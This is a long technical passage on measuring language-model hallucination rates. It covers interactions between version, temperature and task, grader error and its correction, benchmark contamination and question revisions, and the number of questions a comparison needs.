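Version and task interact strongly when the effect is measured in percentage points, because the upgrade lowers the error rate ten times as much for questions as for summaries. There is no interaction when the effect is measured as a ratio, because the upgrade halves the error rate on both tasks. Percentage points are more useful for deciding whether the upgrade is worth its price, since they give the number of errors it prevents, which is 200 per thousand questions but only 20 per thousand summaries. The ratio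 is probably better for predicting the result on a third task. If the old version has an error rate of 10% there, halving it gives 5%, while subtracting 20 points gives an impossible −10%.

The ratios match only because the table counts errors. The share of correct outputs rises by a third on the questions (from 60% to 80%) and by 2% on the summaries (from 96% to 98%), so a tester who reported relative gains in accuracy would find an interaction.

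Real results can show both patterns. Fan and colleagues measured these hallucination rates in conversations with GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.2, both without reasoning:

| Subject | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 52.8% | 46.4% | −6.4 pp | −12% |
| Research papers | 91.1% | 79.4% | −11.7 pp | −13% |
| Medical guidelines | 92.8% | 72.7% | −20.1 pp | −22% |
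| Programming | 50.3% | 36.8% | −13.5 pp | −27% |

As in the invented example, law and research papers had very different changes in percentage points but almost the same relative change. The upgrade's effects on research papers and medical guidelines differ on any scale, because GPT-5 had nearly the same rate on both and the upgrade helped much more with the guidelines.

An interaction can also change which of two models looks better. In Python, 29% of GPT-5's replies and 33% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's contained an invented package or function, a difference small enough to be chance. In Scala, a less common programming language, the rates were 63% for GPT-5 and 41% for Claude.

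### A test of 35 models at four temperatures

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, by JV Roig of the AI vendor Kamiwaza AI, reports a test that processed 172 billion tokens. Roig began with a database of invented facts and used templates to turn them into documents. The models could not have memorised these facts, and a program could grade the answers because the database already contained them. The test had three kinds of questions:

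- Extraction questions ask for a fact in one document.
- Aggregation questions require several documents, for example to count or add things up.
- Trap questions ask about something that does not exist in the documents or about a detail that a document leaves out, so any specific answer is a fabrication.

Roig tested 35 open models with 1 to 480 billion weights, running each eight times at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. All 35 received 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 also received 128,000, and 11 received 200,000.

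With 32,000 tokens, overall accuracy at each model's best temperature ranged from 24.8% for Llama 3.2 1B to 97.4% for GLM 4.5, a span of more than 72 percentage points. Going from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens lowered accuracy by a median of 10.4 points. Temperature mattered much less, with a median gap of about 2 points between a model's best and worst settings.

Part of that 2-point gap is chance, since the best of four noisy averages will always beat the worst. When Roig ran seven models at the same temperature on two kinds of hardware, each model's accuracy differed between the two by an average of 0.6 points. The 2-point gap is between the best and worst settings, whichever those were, although Roig describes it as the accuracy advantage of T = 0.

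Some models were more sensitive to temperature, with a gap of 7.9 points for Llama 3.1 405B and 8.8 points for Llama 3.2 3B. On aggregation questions alone, the gap reached 10.6 points for Qwen 2.5 32B.

### How much an upgrade changes

The 72-point span exaggerates the effect of model version, because few people choose between a model with 1 billion weights and one with several hundred billion. Comparing successive releases is fairer. Roig's results include six such pairs, shown here with 32,000 tokens of documents. Each model's accuracy is given at the temperature where it was most accurate, and its fabrication rate at the temperature where it fabricated least.

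| Older and newer version | Accuracy | Fabrication on trap questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, V3.1 | 80.0% → 95.5% | 26.5% → 6.4% |
| GLM 4.5, 4.6 | 97.4% → 93.3% | 1.2% → 7.0% |
| GLM 4.6, 4.7 | 93.3% → 86.4% | 7.0% → 16.3% |
| MiniMax M2, M2.1 | 95.3% → 96.0% | 6.6% → 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 3.3 70B | 69.8% → 66.6% | 49.5% → 41.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, 4B 2507 | 55.3% → 79.4% | 57.4% → 25.3% |

The median change in accuracy, up or down, is 5.5 points. That is more than the typical effect of temperature, but by far less than a comparison of 72 points with 2 suggests. Accuracy fell in three of the six upgrades. Llama 3.3 70B was less accurate than its predecessor even though it fabricated less.

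### Fabrication and document length

These are the lowest fabrication rates that Roig recorded for six of the models at any temperature:

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
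| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 56.7% | Not tested |

With 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate of all 35 models, and the median was about 26%. At 200,000 tokens, none of the 11 models had a rate below 10%. Most users would see higher rates, because they do not know in advance which temperature suits their model best.

Model and document length interact. GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next 80B fabricated equally often with short documents, but GLM 4.6 did so almost seven times as often as Qwen3 with the longest ones. Length can also reverse the effect of an upgrade. GLM 4.7 was 6.8 points less accurate than GLM 4.6 at 32,000 tokens and 19.5 points more accurate at 200,000.

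The type of question matters in a similar way. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B got 91% and 90% of the extraction questions right, but they fabricated answers to 3% and 50% of the trap questions, respectively. Judged only on extraction questions, the two models would have seemed about equally reliable.

Roig tested no proprietary models, so the results may not apply to Claude, GPT or Gemini. The documents were all in English, and because they were produced from templates, they may be easier or harder to search than real business documents. Kamiwaza AI also has a commercial interest in how companies use AI with their documents, although a program did the grading and Roig says the company will release the data.

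### Whether a higher temperature reduces fabrication

Roig states that higher temperatures reduce fabrication "for the majority of models". Roig bases this claim on 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. The lowest fabrication rate occurred at T = 0 in 42 of them and at a higher temperature in the other 48.

The count does not support the claim, because it pools three settings (0.4, 0.7 and 1) against one. If temperature made no difference and all four settings were equally noisy, T = 0 would come first in about a quarter of the combinations, or 22 or 23. It came first nearly twice as often, while the other three settings came first in 16 combinations each on average. The same problem affects overall accuracy, where T = 0 was best in 60% of the combinations. Roig presents this as a weak result, but it is more than twice the 25% expected by chance.

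The count is not good evidence in favour of T = 0 either. The 90 combinations are not independent, since many of them pair the same model with a different document length or type of hardware, so the temperature that suits one model can be counted several times. T = 0 may also win too often because its eight runs give nearly identical answers, and averaging them removes little of the chance variation. Its average is therefore more likely to be unusually high or low, which makes T = 0 more likely to come first, and also more likely to come last, even if temperature has no effect overall.

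The average fabrication rate at each temperature would be better evidence than a count of winners. Roig describes these rates for DeepSeek V3.1 with 32,000 tokens of documents. On one type of hardware, fabrication rose gradually from 6.4% to 8.4% as the temperature increased. On the other, it stayed at exactly 14.4% at temperatures from 0 to 0.7, which Roig attributes to a fault in the software that ran the model.

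### Endless loops in long documents

The study has stronger evidence that T = 0 can stop a model from finishing its answer. Roig counted the replies that reached the maximum length, usually because the model was repeating itself. Few did with 32,000 tokens of documents, whatever the temperature, but longer documents made the setting important:

| Model and document length | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
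|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.1% | 10.6% | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3 4B 2507, 200,000 tokens | 13.3% | 12.4% | 11.1% | 8.4% |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.6% | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.6% | 1.6% | 0.3% | 0.05% |

Temperature and document length interact here. Greedy decoding is already prone to loops, and a long document may give the model more chances to enter one.

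Roig emphasises the ratio for GLM 4.7, which looped 48 times as often at T = 0 as at T = 1, but the difference was only 2.5 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B looped 7 times as often, a larger difference of 12 percentage points. A looping reply is not necessarily false, so a tester should count it separately from fabrication. For someone who needs an answer from a long document, though, avoiding loops may matter more than the small differences in accuracy between temperatures.

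### Successive GPT versions on three tasks

In *Robustness Over Time* (2023, later extended to newer models), Liu, Cong and colleagues tested ten snapshots of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on question answering, dialogue and summarisation. They took queries with known correct answers and had Mistral 7B, a small open model, write three false answers to each. They favoured the false answer least similar to the correct one, and people checked the selection. The GPT models then chose between the correct answer and the selected false one at temperature 0, so random guessing would score 50%.

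| Snapshot | Question answering | Dialogue | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 77.4% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 55.4% | 66.9% | 69.4% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 68.5% | 68.5% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 70.5% | 66.9% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 74.0% | 73.6% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 80.8% | 76.6% | 60.2% |

GPT-4o improved with each snapshot on question answering and dialogue, but its last snapshot was the worst of the three on summarisation, 21 points below the one before. GPT-3.5 got better at summarisation but ended below its starting point on the other two tasks. Version and task therefore interact in both families. An average over the three tasks would hide this, since GPT-4o's average rises from 70% for the first snapshot to 73% for the last.

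A model might reject a false answer when the true one is listed beside it, yet write a false answer when it has to produce its own. Gekhman and colleagues trained a classifier that revealed a similar gap between recognising a true answer and producing it. The reverse can also happen, because a model may choose one of Mistral's errors that it would never have made itself.

The drop in summarisation is especially hard to interpret. The correct summaries came from a collection of news articles with short, ready-made summaries. The last GPT-4o snapshot may have chosen Mistral's version for its style or level of detail, which would not necessarily mean that the snapshot's own summaries are less faithful. The test also allowed only a one-token reply, so a change in how the model handles that format could have lowered its score.

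Temperature complicates comparisons between model families. Liu, Cong and colleagues ran the GPT models at T = 0 but the Llama and Qwen models at 0.6, so a difference between GPT and Llama in their results could come from the model or the temperature.

### Whether the effect of temperature depends on model or task

Fan and colleagues varied model, temperature and subject in the same test. On average, GLM-4.7 hallucinated 17.1 points more often than Claude Opus 4.5 at T = 0 and 17.9 points more often at T = 1, so temperature hardly changed the gap between the models. The gap varied greatly by subject, from 5 points for medical guidelines to 34 for programming at T = 0, although the rates for those two subjects use different units.

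*MemoReason* (2026) directly tests whether temperature interacts with question type. It compares models' accuracy on factual questions with their accuracy on wholly fictitious ones, where remembered facts cannot help. At T = 0, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, got 69.7% of the factual questions right and 66.5% of the fictitious ones, a gap of 3.2 points. At T = 0.5, the gap was 3.4 points. For both this model and Qwen3.5-27B, raising the temperature to 0.5 or 1 changed the gap by at most 0.3 points, and no change was statistically significant.

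A broader experiment also found almost no effect of temperature, though it measured accuracy on classification and multiple-choice questions rather than truthfulness. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on six datasets. Each question was run under 24 conditions, which combined two temperatures, two wordings, two numbers of worked examples and three levels of random noise in the prompt. Temperature accounted for less than 0.01% of the variation in scores on every dataset, while noise in the prompt accounted for up to 0.5%. But the experiment compared only temperatures of 0.2 and 0.6, so it doesn't show what happens at T = 1.

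The size of the interaction between model and task in their scores also depends on the scale used to measure it. Accuracy ranged from 95% to 97% on labeling film reviews as positive or negative and from 34% to 68% on graduate-level science questions, so the gap between the best and worst models was 2 percentage points on one task and 34 on the other. The worst model made about 1.7 times as many errors as the best on the reviews and 2.1 times as many on the science questions. These ratios are rough because each dataset had only 100 questions, but they are much closer to each other than the gaps in percentage points are.

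Two medical studies found small effects on tasks where the model was given the relevant information. *The Impact of Temperature on Extracting Information From Clinical Trial Publications* reports an accuracy of about 98% for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at every temperature from 0 to 2. This figure covers only replies in the correct format, which fell to 93% of replies for GPT-4o and 92% for GPT-4o mini at T = 2. If replies in the wrong format count as failures, GPT-4o's success rate drops from 98% to 92%. High temperatures still reduced its performance far less than they reduced GPT-3.5's in the tests by Renze and Guven. The newer model, the easier task or both could explain this.

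*Evaluating Large Language Models for Standardizing Clinical Data* tested how well models matched items of patient data to the fields of a standard format for health records. At temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, GPT-4o scored 76.5%, 73.2% and 76.8%, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.3%, 56.3% and 54.3%. Llama's steady decline suggests an interaction between model and temperature, but it is small compared with the 17 to 22 point gap between the models. The study did not test whether the decline could be due to chance.

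The evidence for an interaction between model and temperature is stronger when the temperature range extends to 2. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* defines a "breaking" temperature for each fact, the lowest at which a model that knew the answer gets it right less than half the time. The paper combines this temperature with the model's initial certainty into a score, where a higher score means more stable answers. Smaller models scored 0.76 and larger ones 0.93. Numerical facts were more resistant than other types of fact.

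The result of comparing two capable models at one temperature between 0 and 1 will probably hold at other temperatures in that range, but it is much less likely to hold on a different task.

### Ranking the effects

| What changes | Source | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | Fan and colleagues | Under 0.5 pp on average, in two models |
| Temperature, best against worst setting | Roig | About 2 pp in accuracy |
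| Version, one release to the next | Roig | 0.7 to 24 pp in accuracy, median 5.5 pp |
| Version, GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | Fan and colleagues | 13 pp on average |
| Document length, 32,000 to 128,000 tokens | Roig | Median 10.4 pp in accuracy |
| Subject, law to medical guidelines | Fan and colleagues | 41 pp for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Model, worst to best of 35 | Roig | 72 pp in accuracy |

Temperature typically has the smallest effect as long as it stays between 0 and 1. Whether model version or task type matters more is less certain, because the size of each effect depends on the range a study covers. Truthfulness usually varies less from one release to the next than from one subject to another, but it can vary more across all 35 models than across subjects. A very high temperature can outweigh the other two factors by making the text incoherent.

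Of the three effects, task type has the least comparable figures. Subject and document length are features of a task, but comparing results across them does not measure the difference between answering from memory, summarising and conversing. Tests of these three tasks also count errors in different units, so subtracting one published rate from another does not give the effect of the task.

### Combinations that no one has measured

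No published experiment appears to vary version, temperature and all three types of task together while counting false statements. Li, Sleem and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models*, tested temperatures from 0 to 2 on datasets for six different capabilities, but a capability score is not a rate of false statements. The closest experiments each leave a gap:

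| Task | Closest experiment | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book questions | *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*: five models, T from 0.2 to 2 | Questions the models get wrong at T = 0, and newer models |
| Questions about documents | Roig: 35 open models, T from 0 to 1 | Proprietary models, and temperatures above 1 |
| Summarisation | Liu, Cong and colleagues: ten GPT snapshots at T = 0 | Summaries the models write themselves, at several temperatures |
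| Conversation | Fan and colleagues: two models, T from 0 to 1 | Successive versions of one model, and conversations about a supplied text |

Larger versions of these tests would not fill the gaps. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes variation that shrinks with more questions, prompt wordings or repeated runs from the effects of fixed choices such as the model and the temperature. Another thousand questions at T = 0 would make that result more precise but would not measure truthfulness at T = 1.

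Only developers can test some of the missing combinations, because some proprietary models do not let users set the temperature.

Open models have no such restriction. A tester could run DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 on closed-book questions and summarization at temperatures of 0 and 1, in all eight combinations. The results would show whether the upgrade improves truthfulness more on one task than the other, and whether that difference changes with temperature.

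## How graders and changing tests distort comparisons

A test of all eight combinations of model version (DeepSeek V3 or V3.1), temperature and task type would still need a grader to decide which outputs are false. Graders miss some false statements and reject some true ones, so the rate of false outputs they report can differ from the true rate. Testers also revise their questions and replace their graders, which can change a model's score even if the model stays the same.

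### How a grader's mistakes enter the rate

Two numbers describe how accurate a grader is. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of false outputs that it catches, and specificity (Sp) is the share of true outputs that it passes. If p is the true rate of false outputs, then

observed rate = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

The first term is the falsehoods the grader catches, and the second is the true outputs it wrongly fails. Suppose a grader with Se = 0.80 and Sp = 0.95 checks 1,000 outputs from each of two invented model versions:

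| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 5% | 3% |
| False outputs caught | 40 of 50 | 24 of 30 |
| True outputs wrongly failed | 47.5 of 950 | 48.5 of 970 |
| Observed rate | 8.75% | 7.25% |

The new version makes 40% fewer false statements, but the rate measured by the grader falls by only 17%. The true difference between the versions is 2 percentage points, while the measured difference is 1.5, because the grader's errors multiply any true difference by its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which is 0.75 here. More than half of the outputs that the grader marks as false are true.

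The same grader would make a very unreliable model look better than it is. With these values of Se and Sp, the grader's two kinds of mistake cancel out when the true rate is 20%. The observed rate is too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when it is above. For example, a true rate of 60% appears as 50%.

### Correcting the rate

A tester who knows Se and Sp can solve the formula for the true rate:

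p = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists use this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It gives (0.0875 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 5%, for the old version and 3% for the new one.

The corrected rate is very sensitive to Sp when false statements are rare. If the observed rate is 8.75% and Sp is 0.93 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate is 2.4%, and if Sp is 0.97, it is 7.5%. A tester would have to check about 460 true outputs by hand to know Sp to within 2 percentage points. The formula can also give an impossible negative rate. For example, an observed rate of 4% with Sp = 0.95 gives a corrected rate of −1.3%, which means that Sp is wrong or the sample is too small.

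Correcting for a poor grader also magnifies random error, because the formula divides by Se + Sp − 1. HalluJudge, the grader in *HalluDial*, seems to have caught only about 18% of the hallucinations in ordinary replies. Even if it never marked a true reply as a hallucination, the correction would multiply any random error in its measured rates by more than five.

The correction also needs values of Se and Sp that hold for each condition. If a new version has the same true error rate of 5% but its errors are subtler, so that Se falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the observed rate drops from 8.75% to 7.75% and the new version appears to have improved. Testing the grader on planted errors doesn't solve this. HalluJudge caught nearly all the hallucinations that GPT-4 wrote on purpose, so a correction based on that result would have changed its rates very little.

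### Graders find some tasks harder than others

Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Halluverse-M3*, took correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and human-written summaries of dialogues, and used GPT-4o to plant one error in each text. Native speakers checked the altered texts in English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. Fourteen models then saw each original beside its altered version and had to name the type of error. These are the shares that two of the models got right in English:

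| Type of error | GPT-4o, answers | GPT-4o, summaries | Mistral 7B, answers | Mistral 7B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong person, place or other entity | 96.1% | 90.1% | 77.5% | 69.8% |
| Wrong relation, such as the order of events | 86.7% | 79.0% | 66.2% | 58.4% |
| Unsupported statement | 74.4% | 67.6% | 52.9% | 45.1% |

All 14 models did worse on summaries, by 7 to 9 points in English, and all did worst in Hindi. The direction is clear, but the size of the gap is less certain, because it is exactly 9.1 points for eight of the models and separate measurements would normally vary more than that.

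These scores are not values of Se or Sp. Every altered text contained an error, so the test did not measure how often the models would fail a true text. The models also had an error-free copy to compare with the altered text, which a real grader does not have. Still, if errors in summaries are harder to identify, part of a measured gap between tasks may come from the grader.

When a grader's accuracy differs between tasks, either task can look less reliable than the other, even if their true error rates are equal. Suppose that 10% of answers and 10% of summaries are false. A grader with a sensitivity (Se) of 0.95 and a specificity (Sp) of 0.98 on answers marks 11.3% of them as false. If Se is 0.80 and Sp is 0.90 on summaries, it marks 17% of them as false, and summarising looks much less reliable than answering. If Se is 0.80 but Sp stays at 0.98, it marks 9.8% of summaries as false, and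 summarising looks slightly more reliable.

### Whether graders favour certain models or styles

In *Halluverse-M3*, GPT-4o was the best at identifying errors it had inserted itself. Abdaljalil and colleagues expected this, since a model may recognise its own patterns of error. But GPT-4o beat GPT-4.1 by only 1.5 points on English answers, and may simply be better at the task.

A grader might also be lenient towards models from its own family. To reduce this bias, Artificial Analysis uses panels of Claude, GPT and Gemini models to grade AA-Briefcase, its test of office work. On *GDP.pdf*, a test of questions about long documents, it does not tell the grader which model wrote an answer, although the style might still reveal it. Neither precaution shows how large the bias would otherwise be. AA-Omniscience has a single grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which also grades other OpenAI models, but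 comparing short replies with reference answers probably leaves less room for favouritism than judging essays.

A grade can depend on an answer's form as well as its content. In the experiments by Dutta and colleagues, the grader rejected some correct answers because they were in full sentences. AA-Briefcase's graders cannot open the sources that a document cites, so Artificial Analysis tells them to judge whether citations are present, specific and well-formed. A plausible but invented citation would pass this check, but *HalluHard*'s grading system would catch it because it looks up each source.

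Few studies have directly measured how well graders handle high-temperature text. One difficulty is how to score unusable replies. In the study of clinical trial publications, GPT-4o's accuracy at T = 2 depended on whether replies in the wrong format were counted. A grader that extracts claims may find none in an incoherent text, and so mark nothing as false. Values of Se and Sp measured at T = 0 may therefore be wrong at T = 1.5, so people would need to check some outputs at each temperature.

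### Wrong answers, leaked questions and outdated facts

A consistent grader still makes mistakes if the reference answers are wrong. If 3% of them are wrong, a model that gives the true answer to every question gets a measured false-answer rate of 3%, and a later version could lower that rate only by giving false answers that match the wrong references. Wrong reference answers have the largest effect on comparisons between strong models, because they account for a larger share of those models' apparent errors.

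Test questions can also leak into training data, which researchers call contamination. A model may then answer correctly because it has seen the test. Contamination usually favours the newer version, since its training data tend to include more recent web pages. The original AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions, of which 600 were public. Suppose a model answers 60% correctly, answers 10% falsely and declines 30%. Its successor differs only in having memorised the answers to the public questions. If the public questions are typical of the whole test, accuracy rises to 64% and the false share of all replies falls to 9%. The hallucination rate as Artificial Analysis calculates it stays at 25%, because false answers and abstentions fall by the same proportion.

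Private questions reduce this risk. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private test sets more weight in its Intelligence Index to prevent gaming. When it launched AA-Omniscience v1.1 in October, it also compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions, and reported an average difference of only 0.2 points and a correlation of 0.991. Models available at launch had had little chance to train on the public questions, so this result does not show that those questions will stay uncontaminated. But it does provide a baseline. If later models do much better on the public questions than on the private ones, contamination is a likely cause.

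Outdated reference answers tend to favor older models. If a test asks who runs a company and the company later changes its chief executive, an older model may match the outdated answer while a newer one gives the true answer and is marked wrong. Updating the questions can then put the older model at a disadvantage, because its training data end before the change. Jackson and colleagues designed AA-Omniscience so that an automated system could keep adding recent facts. This keeps the test relevant, but scores from different years may come from different questions.

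### Changes of grader

Some grader changes are unavoidable. Artificial Analysis first graded AA-Omniscience with Gemini 2.5 Flash and had to switch to Gemini 3 Flash Preview when Google deprecated the older model. In August 2026, it replaced that grader with GPT-5.6 Luna, chosen for its strong agreement with human judgment (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

It describes the effect on scores as small, since most models moved by less than a point on the Intelligence Index. That is weak evidence that hallucination rates stayed the same, because the hallucination rate counted for only 4% of the index at the time. A 10-point change in that rate would have moved the index by just 0.4 points.

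Two organisations can also get different scores from the same questions. Artificial Analysis and Surge AI both run the tasks in *GDP.pdf*, which Surge AI created, but they use different graders and supply the documents in different forms. Artificial Analysis warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

### OpenAI's warnings about older scores

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card warns that scores from earlier cards that don't appear in its table are generally not directly comparable with the new ones, because policies, graders, datasets and other details of measurement change. The warning accompanies tests of how models handle harmful requests, but the same reasons apply equally to tests of truthfulness.

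The other warning is that the scores OpenAI does include for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. Suppose a model had an error rate of 10% at launch, an update cut it to 7%, and its successor has a rate of 6%. The successor's card would correctly show an improvement of 1 percentage point over the updated model, but people who had used only the launch version would see an improvement of 4 points.

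Even the scores in one card can change. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on the HealthBench medical tests because it had configured them wrongly. The same day, it noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests, and it added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Anyone who quotes a result from the card should record the date as well as the model.

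### Why Gemini 4 Argon's rate fell

In autumn 2026, the reported hallucination rate of Google's Gemini 4 Argon on AA-Omniscience fell from 15.1% on the original test to 4.3% on version 1.1, but the test had also changed a great deal. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed the 600 public questions and those that had become too easy, added new questions, and updated others that were ambiguous or contained errors.

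The settings and the grader appear to have stayed the same. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published on 30 September, reports results at the "high" reasoning setting, and the current ranking lists the model at the same setting. GPT-5.6 Luna became the grader in August and was still the grader after the questions changed. Artificial Analysis reports no change to the model. Google could have updated Argon without announcing it, but the new questions are the only documented difference.

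Artificial Analysis says most models' net scores fell because it removed easy questions. That does not explain the change in Argon's hallucination rate, since removing questions that Argon answered correctly leaves the rate the same. The cause is more likely to be the new questions, the repairs to faulty ones, or the removal of questions that most models answered correctly but Argon got wrong.

Repairs alone could have a large effect on a cautious model. Suppose that Argon and a bolder model each answered 60% of the original 6,000 questions correctly, leaving 2,400 replies that were not correct. Suppose also that each model gave 270 true answers that the grader marked as false because the questions were faulty:

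| | Argon | Bolder model |
|---|---|---|
| Marked false before repairs | 362 of 2,400 (15.1%) | 2,160 of 2,400 (90.0%) |
| Marked false after repairs | 92 of 2,130 (4.3%) | 1,890 of 2,130 (88.7%) |

The accuracy and the number of faulty questions are invented, but the example shows that errors in 4.5% of the questions could explain the whole fall. No single conversion factor can turn old scores into new ones, because the same repairs in the example lower one model's rate by 11 points and the other's by about 1.

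Argon's original replies to the questions that are the same in both versions would help identify the cause. If its hallucination rate on those questions was already about 4%, the removed or repaired questions explain the fall. If it was about 15%, the cause must be the new questions or a change in the model.

Comparing scores from the two versions of the test can make it look as if models have improved when they haven't. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) appeared four weeks after the Argon results, when the index had moved to version 1.1. Carbon's rate of 4% at medium reasoning looks almost three quarters lower than Argon's original 15.1%, but Argon's rate on version 1.1 is also 4%.

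### Checking the grader and rerunning old versions

The most direct remedy is for people to check some of the outputs, including ones that the grader passed. In the first example, the grader failed 8.75% of the old version's outputs. A large enough human check would find that about 46% of those were really false, as were 1.1% of the outputs that the grader had passed. The true rate is then

0.0875 × 0.46 + 0.9125 × 0.011 = 5%

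This method does not require Se and Sp. But the two shares depend on how often the model is wrong, so people have to check a separate sample for each version, temperature and task. These checkers also make mistakes. In *Halluverse-M3*, agreement between the two people who labelled each text averaged 0.83 in English and 0.74 in Hindi, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

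If the same grader is used for every condition, a change of grader can't be mistaken for a change in the model. The grader may still favour some models or be more accurate on some tasks than on others. Using several graders from different companies can help. If three graders each have Se = 0.80 and Sp = 0.95, make independent mistakes and decide by majority vote, the panel has Se = 0.90 and Sp = 0.99. True rates of 5% and 3% then appear as 5.2% and 3.4%. Real graders probably share some mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. In the AA-Briefcase panel, only one of the three members makes each decision. This spreads any bias across companies, but the other two members cannot outvote a mistake.

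Testers who keep every output can regrade the old ones when they have to replace a grader. Artificial Analysis updated all its published results when it switched to GPT-5.6 Luna as its grader, so that readers would not compare scores from different graders.

When a test's questions change, testers have to run the older models on the new questions too. If a provider has withdrawn an older model, testers can still compare its stored answers with a newer model's answers on the questions that both tests share, as long as the same grader marks both sets of answers.

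## How to design a comparison that can detect a real difference

Two model versions can get different error rates by chance, even on the same questions with the same grader. A test includes only some of the questions people might ask, and random sampling produces only some of the answers a model might give. A tester who estimates in advance how much each of these makes the results vary can work out how many questions the comparison needs.

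### Sampling error

If a model gives false answers to a share p of n independent questions, the standard error of that share is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and the 95% confidence interval runs from p − 1.96 × SE to p + 1.96 × SE. For a rate of 10% on 500 questions, the standard error is 1.34 percentage points and the interval is 10% ± 2.6 points, or 7.4% to 12.6%. If testers drew many sets of 500 questions and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the width takes four times as many questions.

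This interval estimates the model's accuracy on similar questions outside the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls this generalized accuracy and distinguishes it from benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the test questions alone. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Most people comparing versions want to know generalized accuracy, because they will ask their own questions.

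The formula works poorly on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against using it on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model makes no errors on 50 questions, for example, the formula gives an error rate of 0% ± 0, even though a model with a true error rate of 5% would get that score about 8% of the time.

### How many questions a comparison needs

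Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size. Suppose the old version's true rate is p₁ and the new one's is p₂, and each answers its own independent set of questions. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each set needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of 10% and 8%, the tester needs 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.0004, or about 3,200, questions per version. With 500 questions per version, the tester would detect this difference only about one time in five.

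Giving both versions the same questions usually reduces the number, because hard questions tend to be hard for both. If d is the share of questions on which exactly one version gives a false answer, the formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

When the versions disagree on 6% of the questions, this gives a sample size of about 1,170 questions. In a test of 1,200, we would expect 48 questions that only the old version gets wrong and 24 that only the new version gets wrong. McNemar's test, the standard method for such data, excludes the other 1,128 questions and calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if each disagreement were a coin toss.

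| Questions on which the versions disagree | Questions needed to detect 10% against 8% |
|---|---|
| 3% | 580 |
| 6% | 1,170 |
| 10% | 1,950 |
| 16.4%, as expected if their errors are unrelated | 3,200 |

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared paired and unpaired analysis on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. Pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15, but 11 of the 40 differences were still too small for the leaderboard's tests to detect reliably. One pair differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, with a p-value of 0.049 by one form of McNemar's test and 0.054 by another. The comparison had about half the questions needed for 80% power.

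Sample-size calculators can also give the wrong number of questions. Some people calculate the sample size for two independent sets and then multiply it by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results. Kotawala shows that, for accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, this method gives 515 questions with three common calculators, about half the correct 1,028.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969. The example mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9. Its assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the number to about 730. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of questions needed.

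### Asking each question several times

At temperatures above zero, a model may answer the same question correctly once and falsely the next time. If a tester asks n questions K times each and averages the results, the variance of the overall rate (the square of its standard error) is

variance = (B + W/K) / n

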